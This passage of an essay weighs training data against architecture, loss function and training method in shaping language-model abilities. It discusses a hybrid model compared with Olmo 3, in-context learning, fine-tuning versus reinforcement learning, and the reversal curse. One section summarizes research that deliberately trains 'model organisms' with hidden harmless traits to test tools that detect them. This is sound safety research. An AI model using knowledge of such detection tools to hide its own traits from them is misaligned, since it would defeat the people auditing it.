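The hybrid reached Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its MMLU score with 49% fewer. If the new layers had only made learning faster, the two reductions should have been about the same. They differed, so the hybrid was probably already ahead on MMLU when the losses were equal. After pretraining it was also better at mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) and worse at code (17.1 against 19.6), though it caught up on code after midtraining. On a test of finding and combining information in prompts of 64,000 tokens, it scored 76.9 against Olmo 3's 70.9, with both models adapted to long text by the same method.

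The comparison was well controlled for a project of this size, but the hybrid had slightly more weights and the researchers changed a few training settings. They also used a slightly different version of the midtraining data, so the pretraining results are the safest to attribute to the architecture.

### Abilities that need both the right data and the right architecture

Language models can often pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) traces this ability to training data in which items come in clusters and many classes are rare. Natural language has both properties. An unusual surname may occur twenty times in one article and almost nowhere else, so looking back through the article helps a model predict the name more than memorizing it does.

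People often rightly cite this as evidence that data creates abilities. But in the same experiments, data with these properties produced the ability only in transformers, not in recurrent networks, which read text into a fixed-size memory.

When an ability needs both the right data and the right architecture, there is no general answer to which matters more. Suppose there are two datasets and two architectures, and the ability appears in only one of the four combinations. The right data raises the success rate from 0 to one half when averaged over architectures, and the right architecture has the same effect when averaged over datasets. But if the right architecture is the transformer, someone who trains only transformers will see success depend entirely on the data. Much of the experience behind the claim that a model is its dataset comes from people in roughly that position.

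### Comparisons of training methods

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning look like another pair of methods to compare on the same data. In 2025, Chu and colleagues used each method to train models on a card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules, for example by giving the face cards different values. Reinforcement learning generalized better to the new rules, while supervised fine-tuning tended to fit the training rules.

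Both cases used the same tasks but different training examples, because reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts instead of solutions written in advance. A fairer test would be to save the attempts from the reinforcement learning run and fine-tune a second copy of the model on the successful ones. If the second copy generalized equally well, the examples would explain the result.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) instead held behavior constant and varied the training method. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have an odd or unwanted trait so that they can test tools for detecting it. The team gave small models one of three harmless traits, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted each run until the trait showed up about equally often, in most cases within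 six percentage points.

How easily the tools could find the trait still varied widely. One tool is a language model that describes another model's internal activity in words. On average, it led to the right trait 41% of the time in these models and 16% of the time in models of a different architecture that had learned the trait from their outputs. Retraining with the examples in a different order made little difference in the one model family where the researchers tried it, so chance is unlikely to explain the variation.

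This is good evidence that models that behave the same can differ internally, but it can't show that the loss function is responsible, because the training data differed too. Some methods used pairs of preferred and rejected answers, others used conversations, and others used documents written to contain the trait. Detection also changed considerably when Szablewski and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed only how they produced the data.

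### Which patterns a network can extract

In many of these cases, the data determines which patterns there are to learn, and the loss function and architecture affect which of them a network can extract. For example, the pairing of a name with a description is in the text whichever way the model reads it, but left-to-right training doesn't teach the model to recall it in reverse. Similarly, a phone book contains the number, but a model with a small fixed memory can't hold the whole book.

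The proposal makes two predictions, though it risks being empty because almost any difference between two models could count as a difference in what they extracted. Data that presents a pattern more directly should help if the pattern is merely hard for a given method to extract, but no data should help if the architecture can't represent it. The first prediction holds for the reversal curse, which reversed strings can repair without any change to the loss. The copying theorem is an example of the second. The results on MMLU and the phone book are consistent with both predictions, since three times as much data nearly closed the MMLU gap but not the phone book gap.

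The positional encodings are a harder case because the lowercase letter always came first in the strings that Jeon and colleagues used, so the data did not settle whether the pairing also holds in the other order. The ALiBi model behaved as if it did, and the model with absolute positions mostly behaved as if it did not. Both models learned the pattern in the data, and their architectures supplied the assumption about the other order. Assuming that a pairing holds in both orders is not always right, because "Alice likes Bob" does not imply that Bob likes Alice. Kitouni and colleagues tested for this kind of mistake with one-way relationships. A model trained with random hiding made none, but a left-to-right model trained on sentences with the names swapped made them 44% of the time.

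Training on a small corpus for many passes also fits poorly with the view that the data specifies the network. The left-to-right models could extract general patterns from the text, and their loss on new text fell for many passes before it began to rise and they went on to memorize. The models could learn both the general patterns and the exact wording from the same data, and dropout changed the balance between them. In such cases the training method affects which patterns a network relies on, even when it could learn any of them.

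A loss function can also change what a model does with a pattern it has learned correctly. Trained with absolute error, the weather model always writes "blue", even if it could represent the exact share of "grey" bulletins.
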